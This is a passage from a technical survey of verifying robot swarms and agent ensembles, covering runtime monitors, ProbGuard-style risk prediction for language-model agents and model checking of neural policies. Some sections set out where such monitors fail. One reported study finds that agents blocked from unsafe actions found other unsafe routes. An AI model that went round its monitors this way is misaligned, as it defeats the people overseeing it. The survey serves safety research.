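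Kurtz's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers a period whose length is fixed before N grows. If it starts with half the population, the behaviour lasts about 13 time units on average among 10 agents and more than 100 million among 100. For most purposes, the equation is therefore safe to use for 100 agents over any realistic period, but misleading for 10.

The equation also fails when very few agents start the behaviour. With a single active agent in a large population, even one of a million agents, the chance that the behaviour dies out early is γ/β, or one half. In the equation, the behaviour never dies out, because any positive starting share of active agents grows to one half.

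### Two answers about one protocol

Take 1,000 agents running the majority protocol, of whom 600 start with Yes. The active agents cancel in pairs until 200 active Yes agents and 800 passive agents remain. Let x be the share of the population that is passive and says No. Passive No agents convert the passive Yes agents, whose share is 0.8 − x, and active Yes agents convert passive No agents back. If every pair is equally likely to meet, then in suitable units of time

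dx/dt = x(0.8 − x) − 0.2x = x(0.6 − x).

This has the same form as the spreading equation, and the share approaches 0.6. The mean-field analysis so predicts that 60% of the agents will keep giving the wrong answer, whereas the parameterised proof guarantees that all of them will eventually give the right one.

Both results are correct. The wrong answer eventually dies out, but in this population that takes more than 10^200 meetings on average. The proof guarantees eventual success but sets no time limit, so for 1,000 agents the mean-field result is the useful one. With ten agents, six of whom start with Yes, the average wait is only about 1,700 meetings, and the proof describes what an observer would see.

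A parameterised proof holds exactly for every size above its bound, but only for the simplified model, and it often doesn't show how long anything takes. A mean-field result gives the time course and typical numbers, but it is approximate at any particular size and unreliable over unlimited time.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, tried to combine the two. Robots choose between two sites, one twice as good as the other, and each adopts the majority opinion among 25 randomly chosen robots. The abstract model records the share of robots in each state, rounded to one of finitely many values, so a model checker can search it exhaustively. The method requires a population much larger than the sample of 25. It follows the average behaviour, as a mean-field equation does, so it does not cover runs that turn out badly by chance.

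The check took about five seconds, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio concluded that the swarm always settles on the better site. That conclusion needs a condition on the starting opinions, because if every robot starts out favouring the worse site, no sample can contain a majority for the better one.

### When the agents differ

Both approaches save work by treating agents as interchangeable, but they can handle a few distinct types. Lomuscio and Pirovano's later tool takes one template per type, and a mean-field model uses one set of equations per type, provided that each type has many agents.

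Replacing different types of agent with one average agent can give the wrong answer. In the spreading example, suppose half of the agents drop the behaviour at rate 0.5 and the other half at rate 1.5. The average rate is still 1, but the steady active share is 56% instead of 50%, because the agents that are slower to drop the behaviour keep passing it to the rest.

Extra agent types add more computation in parameterised verification. An agent with ten states gives 1,023 possible sets of occupied states, and five such types give about 10^15 combinations. Neither approach simplifies a population in which every agent has its own program, because no program repeats. Copies of one neural network share a program, but their inputs and memory usually take far too many values for a method that lists states.

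Even one unusual agent can change the answer. If the spreading example includes a single agent that never drops the behaviour, the behaviour can never disappear, which reverses the long-run result for every finite population. The equation barely changes, because that agent's share of a large population is close to zero, so the prediction of one half stands. A parameterised proof for identical agents would not cover the new ensemble until somebody added that agent to the model.

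## How can a running ensemble be monitored?

A proof about identical agents stops applying when one robot jams or an unfamiliar agent joins the swarm. A runtime monitor avoids this problem by checking the current run, so it needs no model of the agents. Its verdict covers only that run, up to the present.

### From a formula to a monitor

A program can build a monitor directly from a temporal formula. One method, progression, rewrites the formula after every event into the formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give the rules. A basic fact becomes true or false at once, and "next φ" becomes φ. The other operators split into a part about the present and a part about the future:

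- "Always φ" holds if φ holds now and "always φ" holds from the next event on.
- "Eventually φ" holds if φ holds now or "eventually φ" holds from the next event on.
- "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and "φ until ψ" holds from the next event on.

Suppose rescue robots must stay out of a damaged building until a drone reports that it is safe. The formula is "no entry until all-clear", and the monitor processes three events:

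| Event | All-clear? | No entry? | Formula for the rest of the run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots gather at the door | False | True | No entry until all-clear | Not yet known |
| Drone circles the building | False | True | No entry until all-clear | Not yet known |
| Drone reports "safe" | True | True | True | Satisfied |

If a robot had gone in at the third event without a report, both facts would have been false, so the formula would have become false and the verdict would have been "violated". No later event can change either verdict.

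A monitor that rewrites its formula after each event can report a violation later than necessary. For example, no run can satisfy "the siren eventually sounds, and the siren never sounds", but each event without the siren leaves that formula unchanged. Unless the monitor can recognise the contradiction, it will report "not yet known" until the siren sounds.

Another construction avoids the delay by turning the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state at each event. Before the run, a program marks the states from which every continuation satisfies the formula and the states from which none does. During the run, the monitor only has to track the current state and look up its mark. Fischer (2025) notes in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* that the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

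### What a finite run cannot settle

A monitor can find that "the swarm is always connected" is violated, but never that it is satisfied, because the swarm might split later. It can find that "the swarm eventually agrees" is satisfied, but never that it is violated, because the swarm might agree later. Some formulas never get a final verdict. One example is the formula for robot 3, which called for help when its battery ran low: "always, if robot 3 is waiting, then eventually some robot is helping it". If the robot has waited an hour, help may still come. If help came, the next call may go unanswered. The "always eventually" and "eventually always" formulas that Winfield and colleagues wrote for their swarm have the same problem. Fischer reports that a standard monitor can never decide 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of common software requirements.

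With a deadline, a monitor can detect violations of such a requirement, though it still cannot report that the requirement is satisfied. If help must arrive within 100 steps, the monitor starts a countdown when robot 3 begins to wait, cancels it when help arrives, and reports a violation if the countdown runs out.

Fischer's method gives a provisional verdict without a deadline. It assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, that the monitor sees every state exactly, and that no possible step has a probability below a known bound p. The monitor doesn't need to know how many states the chain has. It works as follows:

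1. Record every state and every step between states that the run has shown so far.
2. Suppose that no other steps exist, and find the set of states in which the run would then stay forever.
3. Report "true" if visiting all of those states again and again would satisfy the formula, and "false" otherwise.
4. Attach the confidence score (1/(1 − p))^m, where m is the smallest number of times that the run has left any state in the set.

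The score is a lower limit on how many times more probable the observed run is under the best-fitting chain than under any chain that could make the verdict wrong. With p = 0.01 and m = 3, the score is 1.03, which is almost no evidence for the verdict. With m = 500, it is about 152. Daca and colleagues used the same reasoning to decide when a simulated run may stop, and their 0.7% error is 1/152.

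Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the verdict eventually becomes correct and the score then grows without limit. Before that, the verdict can be wrong. For example, a swarm that keeps splitting and reuniting gets the verdict "false" for "eventually always connected", even if it reunites for good an hour later. The score is also not the probability that the verdict is right, because calculating that would require a probability distribution over all the systems that might be running.

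Like the stopping rule of Daca and colleagues, and for the same reason, this method suits small systems better than ensembles. When many robots change mode independently, the least likely joint step is so improbable that the score stays at about 1 however long the monitor runs.

### When nobody sees the whole ensemble

The discussion so far assumes that the monitor sees every event. Every agent could send its events to a central monitor, but *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) lists several obstacles. Without a common clock, it may be impossible to establish the order of events at different agents. Agents fail independently, and confidentiality rules may prevent them from sharing some data. Most of the work surveyed assumed that no agent crashes and no message is lost.

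Bauer and Falcone instead attach a monitor to each component. Each monitor observes only its own component's facts and rewrites its own copy of the formula. When the most urgent part of the formula depends on another component, the monitor sends the formula to that component's monitor.

Suppose robots A and B must never be in a doorway together, but both are there at step 5. A's monitor detects that A is in the doorway, so it sends B's monitor the condition that remains to be checked, "B was not in the doorway at step 5, and the two are never there together from now on". At step 6, B's monitor checks its record of step 5 and reports a violation, one step late. If A had been outside the doorway, A's monitor could have confirmed on its own that the robots were not there together at step 5.

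A robot therefore needs to send a message only when its own facts don't settle the question. If each robot is in the doorway one step in 20, at most about one step in ten requires a message, whereas a central monitor would receive two at every step. The messages are longer, because they contain formulas instead of single readings. A property that depends on ten robots can also take up to nine steps to settle if the robots have to pass the formula along one at a time. Bauer and Falcone report that their implementation added minimal delay and sent considerably fewer messages than a central monitor would need.

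Their method assumes that the components share a synchronous bus, on which every message arrives by the next step. That is realistic inside a car, where the motivating example was a seat-belt warning, but a swarm has no such bus. *Monitoring Signal Temporal Logic in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) relaxes the assumption about time, requiring only a known bound on how far the clocks drift apart. It uses a constraint solver to reason about signals that lack a common clock.

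### Monitors that work through neighbours

In *On Distributed Runtime Verification by Aggregate Computing* (2019), Audrito, Damiani and colleagues argue for monitors in which agents communicate only with their neighbours. They use field calculus, a small language that provides the formal basis for aggregate programming. Every device runs the same program in rounds. In each round, it wakes, reads its sensors, its own last result and its neighbours' latest messages, computes a new result, broadcasts it and sleeps. The construct `nbr` collects values from neighbours, and `rep` carries a value from one round to the next. Devices need no shared clock and can join or leave at any time.

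Some properties can be checked with only one exchange of data between neighbouring devices. In an evacuation, two people less than five metres apart should not receive directions that send them into each other. Each person's device compares its own direction with those of its neighbours, and raises an alarm if its direction and a neighbour's each point within 60 degrees of the other person.

Connectivity takes longer to check because information has to cross the network. The earlier requirement was that a chain of radio contacts always links every robot to a landmark robot. In an obvious program, each robot reports that it is connected if it is the landmark or if a neighbour reports being connected. This fails when the swarm splits, because two stranded robots would keep reporting to each other that they are connected.

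Counting hops prevents this. The landmark's count is 0, and every other robot takes one more than the lowest count among its neighbours. In a swarm of ten, no chain needs more than nine hops, so a count above nine means the robot is cut off. Suppose two stranded robots start with counts of 1 and 2 and update at the same moments. Their counts become 3 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 4. One robot raises the alarm after eight rounds and the other after nine. A swarm of 1,000 would need a limit of 999 hops, so it could take about 1,000 rounds.

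Audrito, Casadei and colleagues translate formulas of a spatial logic into field calculus, and prove that the translation is correct and that the resulting monitors self-stabilise once positions and sensor readings stop changing. They tested the monitors on a crowd-safety scenario in a simulated city. In a fast-moving swarm, these may never stay constant long enough for the monitors to stabilise, so the verdicts may always be slightly out of date. STREL, the logic with reach and escape operators, also allows the verdict at each location to depend only on its neighbours, but the algorithm in *Monitoring mobile and spatially distributed cyber-physical systems* works offline, after the run.

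*Distributed runtime verification by past-CTL and the field calculus* (Audrito, Damiani and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to monitor temporal properties using a logic that refers only to the past, so every formula is already true or false at each moment. A device's past includes everything it could have learned from other devices' messages. The monitor needs one bit of memory and message space per temporal operator.

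In *Distributed Runtime Verification in Proximity-based Networks*, Audrito, Damiani and colleagues give an example with drones that have to cover several areas. The formula for success is true when each area has been visited by at least one drone. With 20 areas, each message needs 20 bits, whether there are five drones or 5,000. A drone that learns of a visit passes the news on at its next contact.

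Another of their formulas forbids a drone from servicing an area that some drone has already serviced. This includes the drone itself, so a drone that spends two rounds in one area violates the formula unless "servicing" is true only in the round when it arrives. The formula also misses duplicates when two drones out of contact service the same area. Neither visit lies in the other's past, so neither monitor raises an alarm, even after the drones meet.

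### Checking a language-model agent's actions

An agent built on a language model acts by generating text, which may contain commands to read a file, send an email or move a robot arm. A monitor can intercept each command before it takes effect, work out the state it would lead to, and check that state against a policy. The monitor then either allows the command or blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent.

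One such tool, AgentSpec, enforces rules written by engineers or drafted by a language model, such as a ban on opening certain records without authorisation. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProbGuard* that such rules often act too late. For example, a rule against collisions is of little use once a car can no longer avoid one.

Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that the task ends well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents handling transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding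 rests on a single study, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

### ProbGuard: warning before a violation

ProbGuard estimates how a run is likely to continue. Its designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for ten minutes". Each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs and turns the counts into a Markov chain. It adds one to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible, so that those missing from the recordings do not get a probability of zero.

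While the agent runs, PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The calculation takes about 430 milliseconds, but the program can do it in advance for every state, which cuts the delay to under 50 milliseconds for a chain with 32 states.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard's warnings on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and uses no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning in all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms.

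| Threshold for the probability of staying safe | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drives that set off an alarm | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Longest average warning, in seconds | 15.84 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Scenarios with less than one second of warning | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The 38.66-second warning time that Wang and colleagues highlight comes from a setting at which every safe drive also set off an alarm, so alarms did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came too late for most drivers to react. The 15.84-second warning is the same at all three thresholds and at the strictest setting of a competing tool. This would happen if the alarm sounded at the start of the drive, because of how dangerous the scenario was rather than anything the car had done.

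The language-model test used GPT-4o-mini to control a simulated household robot:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

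Warning the agent at 0.9 was better on both measures than stopping it at 0.5. The strictest monitor prevented nearly all the unsafe outcomes, but largely by keeping the robot from doing anything, and nine in ten tasks went unfinished.

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. They calculate that guaranteeing a predicted probability within 0.1 of the true one, at 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. The guarantee would also require the chosen facts to capture everything in the past that affects the future. If the robot behaves differently after two failed attempts and no fact records them, the chain will be wrong no matter how many runs the designer collects.

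Both tests monitored one agent at a time. Extending the method to an ensemble would multiply the number of states, since ten agents with three true-or-false facts each have 2^30, or about a billion, combinations. Counter abstraction, which records only how many agents are in each state, would reduce this number, but the household and driving chains do not use it.

### The risk of a whole sequence of actions

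ProbGuard assumes that the monitor can tell whether each fact is true. Often the monitor can only estimate this, for example when it relies on another, fallible program to decide whether a file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this problem.

In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, sensitive data from A gets through with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak is

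0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the events may not be independent. The tool might fail only on files that really are sensitive, in which case data from A gets through with probability 0.1. In the worst case, this never happens when B is sensitive, so the two risks add up to 0.3. A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would allow the email if it assumed independence and block it if it assumed the worst case. Longer sequences can widen the gap. If an agent runs the same removal tool twice, the probability that both runs fail is 0.01 under independence. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability could be 0.1.

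Finding the exact worst case requires considering every combination of true and false facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This gives a much smaller optimisation problem, and they prove that its answer is never below the true worst case.

They tested the method on 197 sequences of terminal commands and 377 recorded sequences of tool use. They left out sequences with more than 12 inputs and rules because they needed to calculate the exact worst case for comparison, and they generated the checking tools' error rates at random. At risk thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, their monitor blocked every action that the exact calculation would block, and almost none that the calculation would allow. The proof already guarantees that the monitor catches every such action,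 so the informative results are the small number of unnecessary blocks and the speed, which averaged 221 milliseconds on the terminal commands and 303 on the tool sequences. Because the comparison is with a calculated worst case, the tests do not measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

At the 20% threshold, a simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of the terminal commands that needed blocking. This was mainly because it drew a random value from each range when the tools' error rates were known only as ranges, rather than because it assumed independence. In a later comparison, it used the top of each range and caught 96%. Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. When all the files were likely to be sensitive together, only 61% of the actions that the simulation blocked at the same threshold needed blocking, compared with 98% for the new method.

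On long sequences, the worst-case bound rises towards 100%. If an agent combines 50 files, each sensitive with probability 0.02, the worst case is that exactly one of them is always sensitive, and the bound reaches 100%. If the files were independent, the risk would be 64%. A monitor with no information about how the files relate would have to block the action or ask a person, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues worry that people who receive too many requests will approve them without looking.

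The method also depends on knowing what each command does to the data, which is very difficult when agents write and run their own scripts. The tests used recorded sequences, with no agents interacting.

### Monitors between agents

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a monitor between two language-model agents that negotiated by exchanging offers. The monitor checked each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. They ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models. In free conversation, the agents reached agreement in about 97% of trials with one model and 93% with the other. A structured protocol raised both rates to 100%, a gain of one agreement for the first model and two for the second. Adding the monitor made the outcomes vary less with both models. In a task where three agents had to divide goods fairly, they succeeded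 only 4.2% of the time, too rarely to give usable results.

Checking messages one by one can also miss harm that arises only from their combined effect. Suppose a rule allows each purchasing agent to send ten orders a minute to a supplier that can process 500 a minute. If 100 agents all send ten, every order passes the check, but the supplier receives twice what it can handle. Detecting the overload requires a total across all the agents. A monitor could keep that total if every order passed through one gateway, or the agents could compute it together by exchanging counts with their neighbours.

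## Can agents with learned policies be checked together?

A monitor can watch agents without knowing their policies, the rules they use to choose actions, but engineers need to know the policies to check an ensemble before releasing it. Many modern policies are neural networks, which are long formulas with thousands or more adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, a program lets an agent act, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights to increase the reward. Nobody writes the resulting policy, and it can get a good average reward but still occasionally fail disastrously.

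Once training stops, the network always gives the same output for the same input, so a checker can call it like any other function without interpreting its weights.

### Fixing the policies removes the choices

A game for several agents is a Markov decision process as long as the agents' choices are open. If every agent follows a fixed policy, each choice has a definite answer and only chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain. When agents take turns, its probabilities are

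P(s, s′) = T(s, π(s), s′).

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and π(s) is the action given in state s by the policy of the agent whose turn it is. If all the agents move at once, π(s) is a list with one action per agent.

A program can build this chain from the starting state. It queries the right network for an action, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. It then solves the linear equations of ordinary probabilistic model checking. The calculation leaves out states that the trained agents never reach.

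### A hundred agents taking turns

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) tested this construction on several games. In the one with the most players, agents take turns choosing between two slot machines, one riskier than the other, and each earns a reward for staying in the game.

Gross first left the choices open and used Storm, a probabilistic model checker similar to PRISM, to cover all of them. With 23 agents, the model had 100,663,296 states and about 247 million transitions. With 24, it did not fit in the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. The number of states is exactly 12 × 2^23, which suggests that each agent adds a yes-or-no fact (whether it is still in the game), roughly doubling the total. If so, a computer with 64 times the memory could handle only about six more agents.

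With trained policies in place of the open choices, the same computer handled more than 100 agents. The table gives some of the results.

| Game | Agents | States in the chain | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 25 | 50 | 5 seconds | Agent 1 never loses |
| Slot machines | 100 | 100 | 296 seconds | Agent 1 never loses |
| Coin collecting on a 4 by 4 grid | 3 | 199 | 47 seconds | Agents collide with probability 0.36 |
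| Pokémon battle, nearly over | 2 | 6,720 | 401 seconds | Agent 1 uses its healing potion with probability 0.65 |
| Pokémon battle, complete | 2 | Unknown | Over 24 hours | No answer |

The chain for 100 agents has 100 states and 100 transitions, so each state has exactly one successor. Every agent apparently plays safe, and the turn passes round the circle with no chance events. The chain for 25 agents has 50 states and 51 transitions, as expected if a single agent gambles and either survives or doesn't. If all 100 agents gambled, the chain could contain up to 2^100 combinations of survivors. The reduction in states therefore depends on what these agents learned, and a group of reckless agents might have been impossible to check. A Pokémon battle between two agents produced a far larger chain than the game with 100 agents.

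Taking turns also matters, because a state then has only as many successors as the moving agent's action has outcomes. If 100 agents moved at once and each action had two possible outcomes, a single state could have 2^100 successors, even with every policy fixed.

The comparison between 23 agents and 100 is also uneven, because the larger model covers every policy the agents could follow, while the chain covers only the policies they have. The slot-machine agents appear not to affect one another, and the property concerns agent 1 alone, so the coin game is a better test of joint behaviour, although it has only three players. The game's rewards contain no separate penalty for collisions, so the designers could not have learned from the average reward that 36% of games end in one.

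Gross names the time spent querying the networks as the main limit. The times in the table work out to about 0.1 seconds per state with 25 agents and 3 seconds with 100. Networks of this size normally take milliseconds to evaluate, so much of the delay probably comes from the surrounding software.

The method also replaces a randomised policy with its most likely action. An agent that gambles on 40% of its turns would pass as one that never gambles. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to policies that choose at random. In that case, each transition probability is an average over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them:

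P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′).

Many policy networks give every available action at least a tiny probability. The chain then contains every state the agents could reach by any choice of actions, which can remove most of the reduction in states.

### Sampling the trained agents

When the induced chain is too large to build, a statistical model checker can simulate it. The complete Pokémon battle could be checked this way, since each simulated battle needs only the current state and the two networks.

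Gros, Hermanns and colleagues introduced this combination in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). (Timo Gros is not Dennis Gross, who ran the turn-based study.) The team connected neural networks to the checker MODES, which uses the network to choose an action whenever the model leaves a choice open. They tested this on Racetrack, where a vehicle on a grid must reach a goal without hitting a wall. At each step, the network chooses one of nine accelerations, but with probability 0.2 the road is slippery and the vehicle keeps its old velocity.

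The researchers estimated the probability of success from every square of the track and mapped the results. On a ring-shaped track, one network had learned nothing about the upper half. Its training runs had all begun at the starting line, its first success happened to follow the lower route, and it never explored the upper one. The problem was not visible in the curve of average rewards during training. Starting each run from a random square solved it.

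Because Racetrack is a formal model, an exhaustive checker can also calculate the best result any policy could achieve. When the researchers made the road slippery half the time, the network fell well short of this optimum everywhere except near the goal. Simulation alone would have shown the failures but not whether a better policy could have avoided them.

A later study by the same group refined the grid until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per starting square barely changed, as the theory predicts, but the time grew in proportion to the size of the map because the runs became longer. Half-trained networks took the longest to check because their results varied most from run to run, whereas networks early in training crashed almost every time and well-trained ones almost never did.

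According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), researchers have since used the method to improve policies during training and built it into MoGym, a toolbox for training and checking agents. The review also notes that the method needs a formal model that a computer can execute. MultiVeStA is less strict, since it can work with an ordinary simulator.

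Racetrack has a single vehicle, but the method extends easily to ensembles. If 100 agents each consult a network at each of 60 steps, a run requires 6,000 calls. In the Racetrack tests a call took between one and four milliseconds, so the 9,701 runs needed for a one-point margin would take between 16 and 65 hours on one processor. Simultaneous moves and randomised policies cause no difficulty, because each run follows only one outcome.

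### Turning the network into constraints

Each simulated run starts from one position, and the chain-building method needs a finite number of states, but a robot can start anywhere in a continuous area. To cover the whole area at once, researchers translate the network into mathematical constraints.

In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs y = max(0, x). This holds exactly when y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, and either y = x or y = 0. The checker represents the either/or choice with a variable that can only be 0 or 1. It adds constraints for the environment, repeats all the constraints for each time step, and adds one requiring the run to violate the property. As in SLiVER's bounded checks, a solver then either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists from any starting position in the area.

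The difficulty is the number of either/or choices. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies the technique to agents whose networks carry a memory from one step to the next. In one test, two or four agents move around a square that contains as many landmarks as agents, and the checker must determine whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there. Each agent's network has 16 neurons in its recurrent layers, so four agents add 64 choices at every step. The running time grew almost exponentially with the time bound, which went up to nine steps.

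Solvers can skip some combinations. If the checker can calculate that x is positive for every position in the area, then y = x and only one case remains. With such shortcuts and a more compact encoding, Hosseini and colleagues checked five steps of a simulated lunar landing in 50 seconds, while a method from 2019 took 2.4 hours.

They also prove that no algorithm can decide every property that has no time limit, because a network with memory can imitate any computer program. Individual cases may still be provable, for example by finding a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. For a single agent balancing a pole on a cart, this method proved within seconds that one network would never let the pole fall. With another network of the same total size, two of the four checks ran out of time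 after 10,000 seconds. The proofs apply to a simplified model that replaces the curved functions in the equations of motion with straight-line pieces.

### Neural agents in any number

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method for swarms of any size required agents with finitely many states, which excludes most neural networks. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell relax that requirement in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. In their neural-symbolic agents, a neural network interprets the situation, and ordinary program rules then determine which actions are available.

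Their example is a colony that needs a guard. An agent loses one unit of health by guarding and regains one by resting, but if nobody guards, every agent loses two. Each agent starts with two units. Its network classifies it as fit to guard, able only to rest, or dead.

Two agents that each start with 2 units of health can survive indefinitely by taking turns guarding. If the first guards, their health becomes 1 and 3, and if the second guards next, both return to 2. But if both guard in the first round, both drop to 1, and the network in the example allows an agent with 1 unit only to rest. Nobody guards in the next round, and both die, although neither agent's rules look dangerous when read alone.

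The same disaster is possible in a colony of any size, since all the agents might volunteer at once. As in the earlier swarm method, agents observe which actions were taken but not how many agents took each one. Kouvaros and colleagues use this restriction to reduce the question about every colony size to checks on systems with a limited number of agents. They run these checks with VENMAS, an existing tool that uses the constraint method. Its developers had tested it on two aircraft, each with its own collision-avoidance network.

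The proof is about networks and holds for any number of agents, but only if they share one network and start in the same state, and only for properties with a fixed time limit. Proving that the colony can die does not establish how often it would die, because that depends on how agents that are fit to guard decide whether to guard.

### Training against the checker

The methods so far judge a policy after training, and a failed check leaves the engineer to find a better one. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, put a statistical checker inside the training loop. They define a scenario as a starting state together with all the random disturbances that will follow. The procedure is as follows:

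1. Choose a small set of scenarios.
2. Search for network weights that satisfy the safety rules in all of them and make the lowest reward as high as possible. The search tries random changes to the weights and moves in the direction that scores better.
3. Test the resulting policy on fresh random scenarios.
4. If it fails in any, add those scenarios to the set and return to step 2. If enough tests pass without a failure, stop.

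The aim is 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. For a single policy, 459 tests without a failure would be enough. But the loop may test many policies, and each additional policy tested increases the chance of accepting a bad one. Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 consecutive successes for their accepted policies. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so even with 200 attempts, the total chance of accepting a bad policy would stay below 1%.

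Curcio and colleagues checked policies for simulated walking and running robots, one robot at a time. The check rejected 19 of 25 publicly available policies from a popular collection, including all four for the humanoid robot. Their own humanoid policy passed with a guaranteed reward of 12,240, more than the average rewards reported for the ten standard methods they compared it with. On the four-legged "ant", however, the best competitor's average reward was more than 1.5 times their guaranteed reward. They write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate allows it to fall in up to 1% of scenarios.

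The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 core-hours, while standard methods take 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card. The statistics also work for more than one agent, so the same loop could in principle train a whole team. Each test would then have to simulate the team, and the search would have to adjust more weights unless the agents shared a network.

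### When the agents keep learning

Retraining an agent changes its policy and so produces a new Markov chain, to which the checker's earlier verdict no longer applies. An update that improves overall performance can still make the policy worse in some areas. On one Racetrack map, 20,000 further training episodes slightly raised the average reward and the overall chance of reaching the goal, but that chance fell below 25% in an area near the start.

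Updating one agent can change the situations all the others face, so the operator has to check the whole ensemble again. If 100 agents are partway through an update, each may be running the old network or the new one, which gives 2^100 combinations to check. If the agents are otherwise interchangeable, only the number of updated agents matters, which leaves 101 cases.

Agents that learn while they interact are even harder to check. The state of the system has to include every agent's weights, which change at nearly every step, so the system almost never returns to an earlier state. This makes building the Markov chain impractical, but sampling can still work if each run simulates an entire period of learning. To conclude with 95% confidence that learning leads to a failure at most 1% of the time, an engineer would need about 300 such runs without a failure. At ten hours per run, that is 125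 days on one machine. The result would apply only to agents that learn with the same algorithm, from the same rewards and in the same simulated world.

Results that cover every policy still hold if the agents keep learning, because whatever they learn is one of the policies already considered. Storm's calculation for 23 slot-machine agents was a result of this kind. Another tool, UPPAAL Stratego, puts the idea to practical use. According to D'Argenio and colleagues, it first works out all the choices that are compatible with a set of hard safety rules, then uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy among them. Agents could keep learning within the permitted choices without breaking the rules, provided that the model of their world is right. But the tool stores information about individual states, so this approach faces the same memory shortage that stopped Storm at 24 agents.

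## Do the methods carry over to populations of language-model agents?

Sampling needs only a simulator that can be reset and advanced, so the statistical methods can also be applied when an agent in the simulation is a language model. In July 2026, Blando and colleagues put one language-model agent into Schelling's model, where agents move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and used MultiVeStA to compare the modified model with the original.

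### One language-model agent on Schelling's board

The board had 400 squares and about 320 agents, and an agent was happy if at least 70% of its neighbours belonged to its own group. Ordinary agents compared group labels. A prompt gave the language-model agent a passion for blue or red, and it read one sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful" depending on the neighbour's group. For each neighbour, it had to call one of two functions to add one to its count of similar or different neighbours. The original program then used these counts to decide whether the agent was happy or had to move.

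The team tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model. Each received four short messages, three times as a blue agent and three times as a red one. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), consistently counted "The sky is beautiful" as different when acting as a blue agent and as similar when acting as a red one. The 2-billion-parameter model got most single messages right but never finished its answer when it had to count three neighbours at once. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters made no mistakes, and the team used the 4-billion one because it was faster.

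MultiVeStA then estimated the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, and 20 runs of each version were enough for the requested precision. In both versions the share rose from about 65% to nearly 100%, and the difference between them was not significant at any step in t-tests. The analysis took about 2 seconds for the original and 8,917 seconds, or about two and a half hours, for the version with the language model.

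### How much could one agent change?

The comparison would probably have come out the same if the language model had done its task very badly. The model's agent contributes only 1/320 of total happiness, or 0.3 percentage points. Each move can also affect up to eight neighbours it leaves and eight it joins, so at most 17 agents are affected, including itself, or about 5% of the total. The analysis accepted confidence intervals that reached 5 points either side of the estimate, so an agent that misjudged every neighbour could have passed unless its moves set off a long series of moves by others.

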